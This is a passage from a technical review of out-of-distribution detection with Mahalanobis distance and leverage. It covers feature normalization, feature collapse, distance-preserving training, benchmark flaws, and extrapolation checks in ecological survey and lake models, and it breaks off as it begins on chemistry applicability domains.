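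To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The OOD image now adds about 20 and the ordinary one about 1.5.

They tested this on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Test data | Class-wise | Class-wise, unit length | Relative | Relative, unit length |
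| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five OOD collections | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| NINCO only | 53.8% | 42.9% | 49.2% | 43.2% |

Dividing by length improved the class-wise average in 41 of the 44 networks. The largest gain was for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, where the rate at which the detector accepted OOD images fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Before the change, the detector accepted OOD images about as often as ordinary ones.

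Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, and a measurement on ordinary images helps explain why. Müller and Hein calculated how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaged over random directions. Dividing by length lowered this figure from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2 network but left it at 0.05 for one augreg ViT. An operator can make the same check without any OOD images.

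Feature length also explains why the detector fails on some very simple images. A black or single-colour image tends to cause weak activations, which give short features, and in the SwinV2 network short features meant a low score whether or not the image was OOD. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images as in-distribution. The original score failed on 10 kinds with a SwinV2 network and on 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. With features divided by their length, the score did not fail on any kind with either network.

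The remaining error is large. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the average network still accepts 43% of NINCO images. The choice of network can matter more than the correction. Across eight classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, dividing by length lowered the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%, but the corrected results ranged from 18.6% for a small pretrained ViT to 74.5% for a 34-layer ResNet.

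### How far ordinary data predict success

Janiak and colleagues used ImageNet and the same five OOD collections to compare the scores on a wide range of transformer networks, including some trained without labels. No score was best for every network. The table lists average FPR95 values. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Class-wise | Class-wise, unit length | Relative |
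| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 33.8% | 34.5% | 41.4% |
| Augreg ViT, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 35.7% | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| ViT based on CLIP, fine-tuned twice | 33.5% | 27.8% | 32.5% |
| Average of 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 38.3% |

The relative score helped most with networks that had been pretrained on large collections but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a network detected out-of-distribution inputs. A large DeiT3 network with 85.7% accuracy had a class-wise FPR95 of 36.6%, while the augreg ViT in the table had a slightly lower FPR95 with an accuracy of 78.5%.

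Müller and Hein's study and the newer one by Janiak and colleagues both found that dividing the features by their length makes the medium-sized and large augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k about 3 points worse, but improves a small one. The average benefit was 7.6 points in Müller and Hein's study and only 2.8 in the newer one. Both studies also compared the corrected score with ViM, a detector that combines the classifier's output with the part of the features outside their main directions. Müller and Hein found that their score beat ViM by 7 points on average, while Janiak and colleagues found the two level, at 37.6% and 37.7%.

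The two studies chose different networks, which explains some of this, but probably not all. Both include a large EVA-02 network, apparently with the same training history. Müller and Hein report an accuracy of 90.1% and a class-wise FPR95 of 19.7% for it, while Janiak and colleagues report 84.8% and 37.0%. How each study prepared the images or extracted the features may therefore matter as much as the choice of score, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.

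Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the ordinary features that predict how well a network will do, and two stood out. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates the number of directions in which the features vary near an image, using the distances to its 50 nearest neighbours. The spectral slope measures how steeply the within-class variances λⱼ fall from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale. Networks with a low product of the two tended to have a low FPR95 for all three scores.

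They used this product to adjust how much feature length counts. Their method divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them unit length. The best β, as measured with the OOD images, varied widely between networks and OOD collections. To choose β without OOD images, they calculated the product for values between −2 and 2 and picked the β at the most pronounced peak or trough.

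This reduced the average class-wise FPR95 to 37.2%, only 0.4 points below always using β = 1. For the large EVA-02 network, the chosen β gave 40.2%, worse than both fixed settings. The selection rule is also hard to reconcile with the comparison between networks, where a low product was a good sign, because for most networks the rule picks the β with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues point out that a pattern between networks need not hold within one.

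The sum over directions suggests why ordinary data can indicate how well the score detects OOD images. The score equals the squared length of the deviation from the class mean times a weighted average of the values 1/λⱼ, where each weight is the share of the squared deviation along direction j. If these two factors vary a lot between ordinary images, the scores can too, and a threshold that accepts 95% of those images has to be high. More OOD images then fall below it.

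Even that spread is hard to predict. For each network, Janiak and colleagues fitted a formula based on the dimensionality and the λⱼ to the variance of the log score at different values of β. The median rank correlation was only about 0.54, and it varied widely between networks. The miss rate depends just as much on where OOD images land, which can't be predicted from the ordinary images.

### Two variants that change the distance

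The class-wise score uses only the nearest class mean. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the distances to all the others. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around their mean, while the class means spread out until they are about equally far apart, a pattern known as neural collapse. An ordinary image is then close to one mean and far from the rest. If there are ten classes and the squared distances are 0 to one mean and 100 to each of the others, their variance is 900, compared with 0 for an image equally far from all ten means.

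MahaVar therefore lowers an image's OOD score in proportion to this variance. Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers, its FPR95 was 44.7%, compared with 47.4% for the unit-length class-wise score. The variance alone detected OOD images poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60.

The gains fit the explanation, because a thousand class means can be equally far apart only if there are at least 999 features. AUROC rose by about 0.012 for the two networks with more than 1,000 features, and by 0.003 for a ViT with 768. But the weight on the variance needs tuning, and Kim and Yoon chose it using validation images from OpenImage-O, one of the five collections in the test. A version without the weight did about as well on ResNet-50, which suggests that tuning accounts for little of the gain there.

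Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, change the covariance matrix for every new image. Their concern is that outliers among the training images inflate the variance in some directions, so that OOD images along those directions score too low. They take f, the part of the new image's features that lies in the lowest-variance directions, and replace Σ by Σ − ffᵀ. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, the distance to class k becomes

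Mₖ − (fᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ))²/(p − 1), where p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f.

If p is below 1, the change raises the score, which is the stated aim. But Guo and colleagues expect p to be far above 1, in which case the change lowers the score. Suppose the class means have no component in the low-variance directions and the features there are uncorrelated with the rest. Those directions add p to the distance before the change and −p/(p − 1) after it, which is close to −1 whether p is 50 or 500. The method then works much like the relative score, by removing the contribution of those directions.

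This agrees with an example that Guo and colleagues plot, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and SVHN as the OOD data. The adjusted scores vary and overlap less. They report better results than earlier methods in most of their tests, which used two networks for CIFAR and five for ImageNet.

### What a benchmark ranking leaves open

These benchmarks can show that one score separates ImageNet from NINCO better than another. But an operator needs to know how well the detector will do on unknown inputs, and its performance varies widely with the OOD collection. With the class-wise score, DINOv2 features gave an FPR95 of 1.4% on iNaturalist and 77.3% on SSB-Hard, with an average of 33.8% over all five collections.

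According to Müller and Hein, most of the OOD collections in the benchmark also contain images that belong to ImageNet classes, though NINCO has been cleaned. A detector should accept these images, but the benchmark counts each acceptance as a miss. If a tenth of an OOD collection belongs to ImageNet classes, a detector that accepts 20% of the true OOD images will have a measured FPR95 of about 27.5%.

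The researcher sets the false-alarm rate to 5% on held-out images from the same collection, so the benchmark doesn't test how the rate changes when ordinary images drift, for example after a change of camera. Even without drift, the rate can vary between classes. For the SwinV2 network, Müller and Hein found that the false alarms came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after dividing each feature vector by its length. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, false alarms spread at random would reach about 920 classes. Users who mostly photograph objects from the affected classes would see more than 5% false alarms.

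FPR95 also gives every missed image the same weight. If an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, its label will be wrong, but the harm depends on how someone uses the label. Janiak and colleagues advise against basing deployment decisions on OOD scores alone. The measure also ignores which ordinary images the detector flags, so two detectors can have the same FPR95 even if one flags mainly images that the classifier gets wrong and the other flags mainly images that it gets right.

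## Experiments on why learned features miss unfamiliar inputs

A detector that relies on a network's features can miss an unfamiliar input because the input's features look the same as those of ordinary inputs, or because they differ in a way that barely affects the distance score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran experiments that separate these two causes. They argue that no change to the score can fully fix such detectors, because a classifier need not learn anything beyond what distinguishes its own classes.

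### What the features allow

Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two ViTs) and three collections of OOD images. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary features from OOD features and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labeled OOD examples, which an operator rarely has. If the oracle reached 0.95 and Mahalanobis distance only 0.80, for example, they would attribute 0.05 of the error to the features and 0.15 to the score. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two kinds of features.

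Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the oracle's error irreducible. If OOD features evenly surrounded the ordinary ones, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, while distance from the mean could separate them perfectly. The oracle's performance is still a reasonable estimate of the best achievable, since it learns from the kind of OOD images used in the test.

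In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs overlap the cats in a plot of the two main feature directions. The plot could miss differences in other directions, but Mahalanobis distance uses all of them and still barely distinguished the dogs.

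### Signal lost among irrelevant directions

To measure the other failure, Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the directions for the distance score. They pooled the ordinary and OOD features, found the directions of greatest variance, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The discarded directions had mainly added noise, as in the earlier example of a shift in one direction out of 1,000.

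An operator can't choose the directions this way without OOD examples, and a choice that helps on one OOD collection can hurt on another. For one ViT, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD (images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand) made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative score and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only ordinary data. They improved detection for the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD, but for the ViTs they made little difference or made detection worse.

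The same difficulty affects the ridge constant λ. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which ranks inputs the same way as raising λ. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step, while the fit to ordinary images got worse, so choosing λ by that fit would have given the worst detector. But a large λ hides small deviations in directions that hardly varied in training, as with the two sensors. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that these low-variance directions were the useful ones for detecting house numbers.

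Training on some OOD examples has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines, and a third class, "other", represented by cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Feature collapse

"Feature collapse" occurs when a network gives OOD inputs the same features as ordinary ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network trained to separate the clusters squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

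A linear example shows why training does this. Suppose 1,000 training inputs, split equally between two classes, have two variables. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within each class, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Any weight on the second variable would increase the weight-decay penalty without reducing the classification error, so the best linear features give it zero weight. The input (1, 100) then has the same features as (1, 0). Its input leverage is about 10, but its last-layer leverage is 0.002, the training average. The extreme value disappears because the network doesn't use the second variable, whereas in the tanh example it disappeared because the feature levelled off.

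Detection gets worse only when features collapse, so that OOD inputs lose their distance relative to the spread of ordinary ones. Uniform shrinkage doesn't have this effect. If training made every feature ten times smaller, the covariance would shrink to match and leverage without ridge would stay the same.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compared two networks that had the same test accuracy on a simple two-class task, though the features of one had collapsed.

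### Networks trained on a single kind of image

Collapse should be worst when all the training images come from one source. A classifier of tissue slides, for example, never has to learn the properties that make an image a tissue slide, because every class shares them. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Beyond the Class Subspace* with a theorem and experiments on eight datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and photos of food.

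The theorem concerns detectors that measure the straight-line distance from an input's features to nearby training features. It divides the feature space into a few main directions, roughly as many as there are classes, and the minor directions that remain. It has two conditions:

- The part of the features in the minor directions is small, with an average squared length of at most τ². The proof needs this for both ordinary and OOD inputs.
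- In the main directions, ordinary and OOD features differ by at most ε.

The theorem then bounds the difference between the two distributions of scores, measured as the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, by ε + 4τ². Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative if ordinary features vary substantially in many directions, or if OOD inputs look different in the main directions.

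Even when both conditions hold, the theorem doesn't prove that detection fails. Suppose all ordinary features sit at one point and all OOD features lie 0.1 away in a minor direction, so that ε = 0 and τ = 0.1. The scores are 0 and 0.1, and a threshold between them separates the two groups perfectly. A small difference in scores hides OOD inputs only if ordinary scores vary by more than that. The difference of 0.1 also exceeds the stated bound of 0.04, but the proof uses squared distances, and the squared difference of 0.01 is within the bound.

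The extension to Mahalanobis distance is weaker, because that score magnifies deviations in low-variance directions. Yang and colleagues reply that a ridge constant λ caps the contribution of these minor directions at the feature's squared length in them divided by λ. But if the squared length is 0.01 and λ is 0.0001, the cap is 100, which is no real limit. They also measured the minor directions in ordinary classifiers and found that OOD features were longer there than in-distribution features in 38 of 40 data splits. Mahalanobis distance can use that difference, which may be why it did better than nearest-neighbour distance in their experiments.

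The experiments are better evidence of collapse than the theorem is. In six of the eight datasets, the effective number of directions in which a ResNet-50's 2,048 features varied was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were the datasets of rock and garbage photos, which vary more within each class.

The table gives the error of Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is the reverse of the field's usual definition.

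| Network | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, not trained further | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the dataset | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the dataset | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with a DINOv2 teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence, because they compare the same network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the classes of one domain made the network much worse at detecting images from other domains, but somewhat better at detecting new classes in that domain.

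The last row shows a remedy. Yang and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 to predict the features that a frozen DINOv2 network gave each image, after removing from those features the directions that separate the classes. This forced the ResNet-50 to retain information that classification doesn't need. DINOv2 isn't needed after training, so the method adds no computation in deployment. Accuracy was about the same or better on most datasets but fell by 4.1 points on photos of yoga poses. Even with this training, catching 95% of images from new classes in the same domain would mean flagging more than half of ordinary images.

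### Pulling each class together

If collapse causes missed inputs, a training method that packs each class more tightly might make detection worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested this with CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between an image's features and its class mean. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers, objects from CIFAR-100 and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it.

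This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from one training run. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random seeds, and the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the version without CenterLoss varies as much, the difference between single runs of the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.012, about the size of the reported effect. The result without CenterLoss was higher than all five runs with it, which suggests the effect may be real, but a fair test would repeat both versions.

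The experiment also doesn't isolate the distance score. Ray fed Mahalanobis distance and two other measures into a small network and trained that network on house numbers and noise. The reported AUROC is therefore for a detector trained on examples of two of the three OOD types.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A low AUROC can also come from a faulty test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The detector computed a Mahalanobis distance from 77 measurements of how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. The test counted memos as OOD, but the network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the data and retrained the network,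 the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Balachandran tested whether the same mistake, OOD images leaking into the training data, could also explain the failures on standard image benchmarks. The sign of such a leak is that a supervised classifier separates the OOD class almost perfectly while detectors without labels do badly. Only one of 24 standard dataset pairs showed this sign, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. No OOD images had entered the training data in that case, and the pair is hard because the classes are similar. The check missed 2 of 20 leaks that Balachandran created on purpose, but it still makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the failures in general.

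With the error corrected, a gap remained between supervised and unsupervised detection. The table compares the two on the same 77 numbers.

| Ordinary data and OOD class | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised linear classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photos, house numbers | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Documents, memos | 0.911 | 0.985 |
| Documents, scientific papers | 0.818 | 0.959 |
| Newsgroup posts, Mac hardware | 0.595 | 0.882 |

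The gap fits Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant directions. Balachandran proves that if ordinary and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on how far the OOD mean has shifted but not in which direction. A supervised classifier can learn the direction of the shift and ignore the other directions.

It is less clear that the gap grows as OOD inputs become more similar to ordinary ones. Balachandran reported a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and the OOD inputs' dissimilarity to ordinary ones, but retracted it because the measure of dissimilarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

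### Training that preserves distances

One response to feature collapse is to train the network so that inputs that are far apart keep features that are far apart. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement as

K₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K₂ × d(x, x′),

where d is a distance, f gives the features, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

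DUQ (2020), an early method, added a training penalty to encourage both bounds. SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), instead limits how much each layer can stretch its input, a technique called spectral normalization. It combines this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer's output changes by at most half as much as its input, the sum changes by between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much as the input. Over ten such layers, the guaranteed range widens to between 0.001 and 58 times, so the guarantee is loose in a deep network.

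For images, the lower bound can't hold everywhere. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used reduces them to 640 features. No continuous function can make this reduction without giving some different images the same features, so the methods can only make collapse less likely for the images that matter.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the OOD data. One method's AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and a second method's went from 0.876 to 0.958. In both comparisons, the unconstrained network was a VGG and the constrained one a Wide ResNet, so some of the gain may come from the architecture.

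Mukhoti and colleagues used the same architecture for every method they tested. In their own method, DDU, they train a network with spectral normalization and then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. DDU therefore closely resembles the class-wise score. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of the predicted class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 |
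| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched five networks on house numbers with about a fifth of the compute. But DDU differs from the first row in both training and score, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the distance constraint contributed.

Later tests suggest that the constraint contributes less than its inventors hoped. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, which many ordinary networks already have. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of the constraint and found that it was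 not strongly related to how well the methods detected OOD inputs. They suspect that the distance between pixels is the wrong thing to preserve. For example, moving a photo slightly to one side can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2024) argues that the constraint can itself cause collapse, because a function that can't stretch its input much must keep its outputs close to their mean. This argument is incomplete, since Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when all features shrink by the same factor. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) sets the two constants directly instead of encouraging them with a penalty. Its method did better than DUQ at distinguishing small pictures of clothes from handwritten digits and letters, another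 simple task.

### Earlier layers and broader pretraining

A network's early layers respond to colour and texture, which its last layer may discard. Ray tested whether adding features from an earlier layer improves OOD detection. The AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.916 on house numbers but stayed at about 0.90 on CIFAR-100. This difference is plausible because house numbers look different from CIFAR-10 photos, while CIFAR-100 differs mainly in what the photos show. The comparison again used one run of each version. Lee and colleagues saw a larger gain with several layers, but they tuned the layer weights on OOD examples.

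Pretraining on a broad collection of images gives a network features that its final task does not require. When Li and colleagues tested twelve networks, larger models with broader pretraining generally did better, but performance improved slowly on ImageNet-OOD. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best of six detectors scored lower still.

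Some of the gain from pretraining may arise because the networks saw the OOD classes during pretraining. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Broad pretraining should therefore help most when it covers the inputs the model later receives in deployment.

Adding more training data from the original classes can make detection worse. Li and colleagues found this when they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to three classes. They used the highest class probability as the score, and with more data the uncertainty about the weights no longer affected it much. Ranking inputs by last-layer leverage avoids this particular problem, because more data of the same kind shrinks all the scores by about the same factor.

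### Catching only the inputs that cause errors

One defense of feature-based monitoring is that a monitor needs to catch only the OOD inputs on which the model fails. If a network correctly labels a bright photo of a cat and gives a dark one the same features, it will label the dark one correctly too, and an alarm would waste a reviewer's time. Li and colleagues agree that ignoring such changes is often desirable. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

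The reply fails when the input belongs to a new class. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog, yet the dog's features look like those of a cat. The model may also be confident in its wrong label. Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD collections, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images. An adversary may also seek inputs whose features look ordinary.

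Postels and colleagues tested the defender's criterion directly by measuring how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Their AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photos | Simulated driving in changing light and rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of the predicted class probabilities | 0.782 | 0.854 |
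| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU, distance in feature space | 0.673 | 0.467 |

DDU was good at detecting OOD images in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, but it was worse than the model's own confidence at finding errors, and in the driving simulation it was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, a change in the weather can change the features a lot without changing the correct label.

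Class-wise distance measures unfamiliarity, while the highest class probability measures doubt about the label. Li and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and added them. The sum beat both individual scores for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the class probability can't help when the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, because the network computes the probabilities from those features.

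## Field studies with fixed, hand-chosen inputs

Ecologists and chemists usually choose a model's input variables by hand, so the design matrix stays fixed during training, unlike in a neural network. Both fields have long used leverage, or a closely related measure, to flag predictions that need caution. An operator judging leverage as an alarm would want to know whether flagged inputs had larger errors, how many ordinary inputs the rule also flagged, and whether the test data arrived after training. Few of the studies below report all three.

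### Cook's hull and the gap inside it

In 1979 Cook proposed a boundary for linear models called the independent variable hull. A new input is inside the hull if its leverage is no greater than the largest leverage in the training set. JMP uses the same rule by default.

Cook defined the hull as the smallest convex set that contains all the training inputs, but the leverage rule's boundary is slightly larger. If the training inputs are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), each has a leverage of 0.75. The input (1.4, 0) lies outside the square but has a leverage of only 0.74.

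The rule never flags a training row, but with n training rows it flags, on average, at least one in n + 1 ordinary new inputs, or about 2% when n is 45.

An input in the middle of the data can also be outside the hull, as Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) show in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*. This happens when the data have a gap and the model includes a squared term. For example, ten training inputs at ±3, ±3.5, ±4, ±4.5 and ±5 leave a gap around zero.

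| x | Leverage, straight line | Leverage, parabola |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 5 (largest in training) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 1.50 |

The straight line's predictions are safest at x = 0, but for the parabola, everything between about −2.5 and 2.5 is outside the hull. The parabola's inputs are x and x², and every training row has an x² of at least 9, so x = 0 is outside the range of the x² column. The two groups of points fix the parabola's height near 4 and −4 but leave it uncertain in the middle.

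Conn and colleagues found a hole in the middle of a two-dimensional hull when they used two variables, their squares and their product as inputs. The hole appears only if the model allows for curvature. An analyst who fits a straight line across the gap gets no warning there, even if the true relation is curved.

### From leverage to prediction variance

Ecologists often predict animal counts with models that are linear in the logarithm of the expected count. Many of these models also include prior distributions or spatial effects, in which case the hat matrix is not always well defined. In a linear model, leverage is proportional to the variance of the fitted value, so Conn and colleagues used that variance in place of leverage. Their generalized hull includes a location if the variance of its predicted mean is no larger than the largest such variance at any surveyed location.

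Unlike leverage, this variance depends on the outcomes. The standard deviation of a predicted count is roughly the count times the standard error of its logarithm. A prediction of 100 animals with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale has a standard deviation of about 10, while a prediction of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a standard deviation of about 2. If the largest standard deviation at a surveyed location is 5, the rule flags the first prediction and accepts the second, although the second is far less certain in relative terms. Conn and colleagues acknowledge that for counts the rule mainly catches predictions that are too high.

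For yes-or-no outcomes, the variance of a prediction can fall as an input becomes more extreme, because the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, as Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*. These models use a log-odds scale. If the predicted probability is 0.5, a standard error of 0.3 on that scale becomes a standard deviation of about 0.075 in the probability. If it is 0.999, a standard error of 1.5 becomes a standard deviation of only about 0.0015, so the less certain prediction looks safer. Bartley and colleagues recommend Cook's original rule for these models.

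### Simulated landscapes and a seal survey

Conn and colleagues tested the generalized hull on 100 simulated landscapes, each a grid of 900 cells. The number of animals in a cell depended on three habitat variables, but the models received only two of them. Each simulated survey visited 45 cells and counted every animal in a tenth of each cell's area. One survey design spread the cells evenly, while the other, convenience sampling, favoured cells near a base in the middle of the grid.

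Conn and colleagues fitted three models to each survey: a linear model of the log count, the same model with spatial effects, and an additive model that fits a smooth curve to each variable. With convenience sampling, the first two overestimated the total number of animals by about 30% on average, and the additive model had a smaller bias. When they counted only cells inside the hull, the average bias was slightly below zero. In one landscape, the estimate was 57% too high for the whole grid and 16% too high inside the hull.

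The median bias was close to zero even without the hull, so the 30% average came from a minority of surveys with very large overestimates. A warning is most useful in these surveys.

The standard deviation of a predicted count grows with the count, so the rule tends to remove the highest predictions. This probably accounts for part of the improvement, because it reduces overestimation even if the inputs in those cells are not especially unusual. It may also explain why the remaining bias was slightly negative. The simulation therefore supports prediction variance as a flag for counts more than it supports leverage. It also didn't test change over time, because the surveyed and unsurveyed cells belonged to the same fixed landscape.

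Conn and colleagues then applied the rule to an April 2012 aerial survey of ribbon seals on the eastern Bering Sea ice. The flights covered about 0.4% of each surveyed cell on average. Counts were highest near the southern edge of the surveyed area, and several habitat variables had even higher values beyond that edge.

Two of the models initially predicted implausibly large numbers of seals along the southern boundary, mostly in cells outside the hull. Many of these flagged cells were open water, where a survey of seals on ice would have counted none, so the errors there were clearly large even though nobody had surveyed the cells.

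To correct the models, Conn and colleagues added artificial zero counts in cells with almost no ice. The table gives the new estimates, which do not account for seals the survey missed.

| Model | Whole area | Inside all three hulls | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model of the log count | 65,000 | 53,000 | 12,000 |
| With spatial effects | 64,000 | 57,000 | 7,000 |
| Additive model | 92,000 | 59,000 | 33,000 |

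The highest estimate is 45% above the lowest for the whole area but only 12% above the lowest inside the hulls, so most of the disagreement comes from the flagged cells. The true number of seals is unknown, so the closer estimates inside the hulls show only that the models agree. All three models used the same counts and habitat variables, and they could share an error inside the hulls too.

### Lakes without measurements

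Bartley and colleagues extended the approach to models that predict several outcomes at once. They predicted phosphorus, nitrogen, chlorophyll (a measure of algae) and water clarity for lakes in the northeastern and midwestern United States. The inputs included depth, elevation and the share of surrounding land that was farmland.

With four outcomes, each lake has a four-by-four matrix of prediction variances and covariances. Bartley and colleagues reduced it to one number, using either its trace (the sum of the diagonal) or its determinant. The model was linear, so if every sampled lake had all four measurements, each lake's matrix would be close to its leverage, h(x), times a matrix that is the same for every lake. Both numbers would then rank the lakes almost exactly as leverage does.

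They also tried four thresholds, all based on lakes with measurements. The table shows how many predictions each threshold flagged. The first column of counts uses the determinant, and the second is a separate check on nitrogen that also uses any other measurements a lake has.

| Threshold | All four outcomes | Nitrogen only (5,031 lakes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest value | 0 | 0 |
| Largest value, without influential lakes | 0 | 2 |
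| 99th percentile | 8 | 73 |
| 95th percentile | 37 | 386 |

Cook's rule flagged nothing because a single extreme lake can set the threshold, and a large sample is likely to contain one. The percentile thresholds flagged 1.5% and 7.7% of the nitrogen predictions, against the 1% and 5% expected if these lakes resembled the sampled ones. Some of this modest excess may come from lakes with fewer other measurements, because having fewer measurements also raises the variance.

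Most of the lakes flagged for all four outcomes had ordinary values on each variable but unusual combinations of those values. A decision tree fitted to the flags picked out lakes with more than 26 km of shoreline at elevations of at least 279 m. Bartley and colleagues suggest that many of these may be reservoirs, which their database doesn't distinguish from natural lakes. If so, the flags identified a type of lake that researchers should sample next.

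But the study didn't compare the flagged predictions with measured values, so it doesn't show that they were worse. The best evidence that they might be is a simpler example in the same paper. On a log scale, a straight line fits the relation between phosphorus and chlorophyll well at middle phosphorus levels, but not in lakes with much more or much less phosphorus.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

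Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a molecule's structure. A model's applicability domain is the region of inputs in which chemists consider it reliable.

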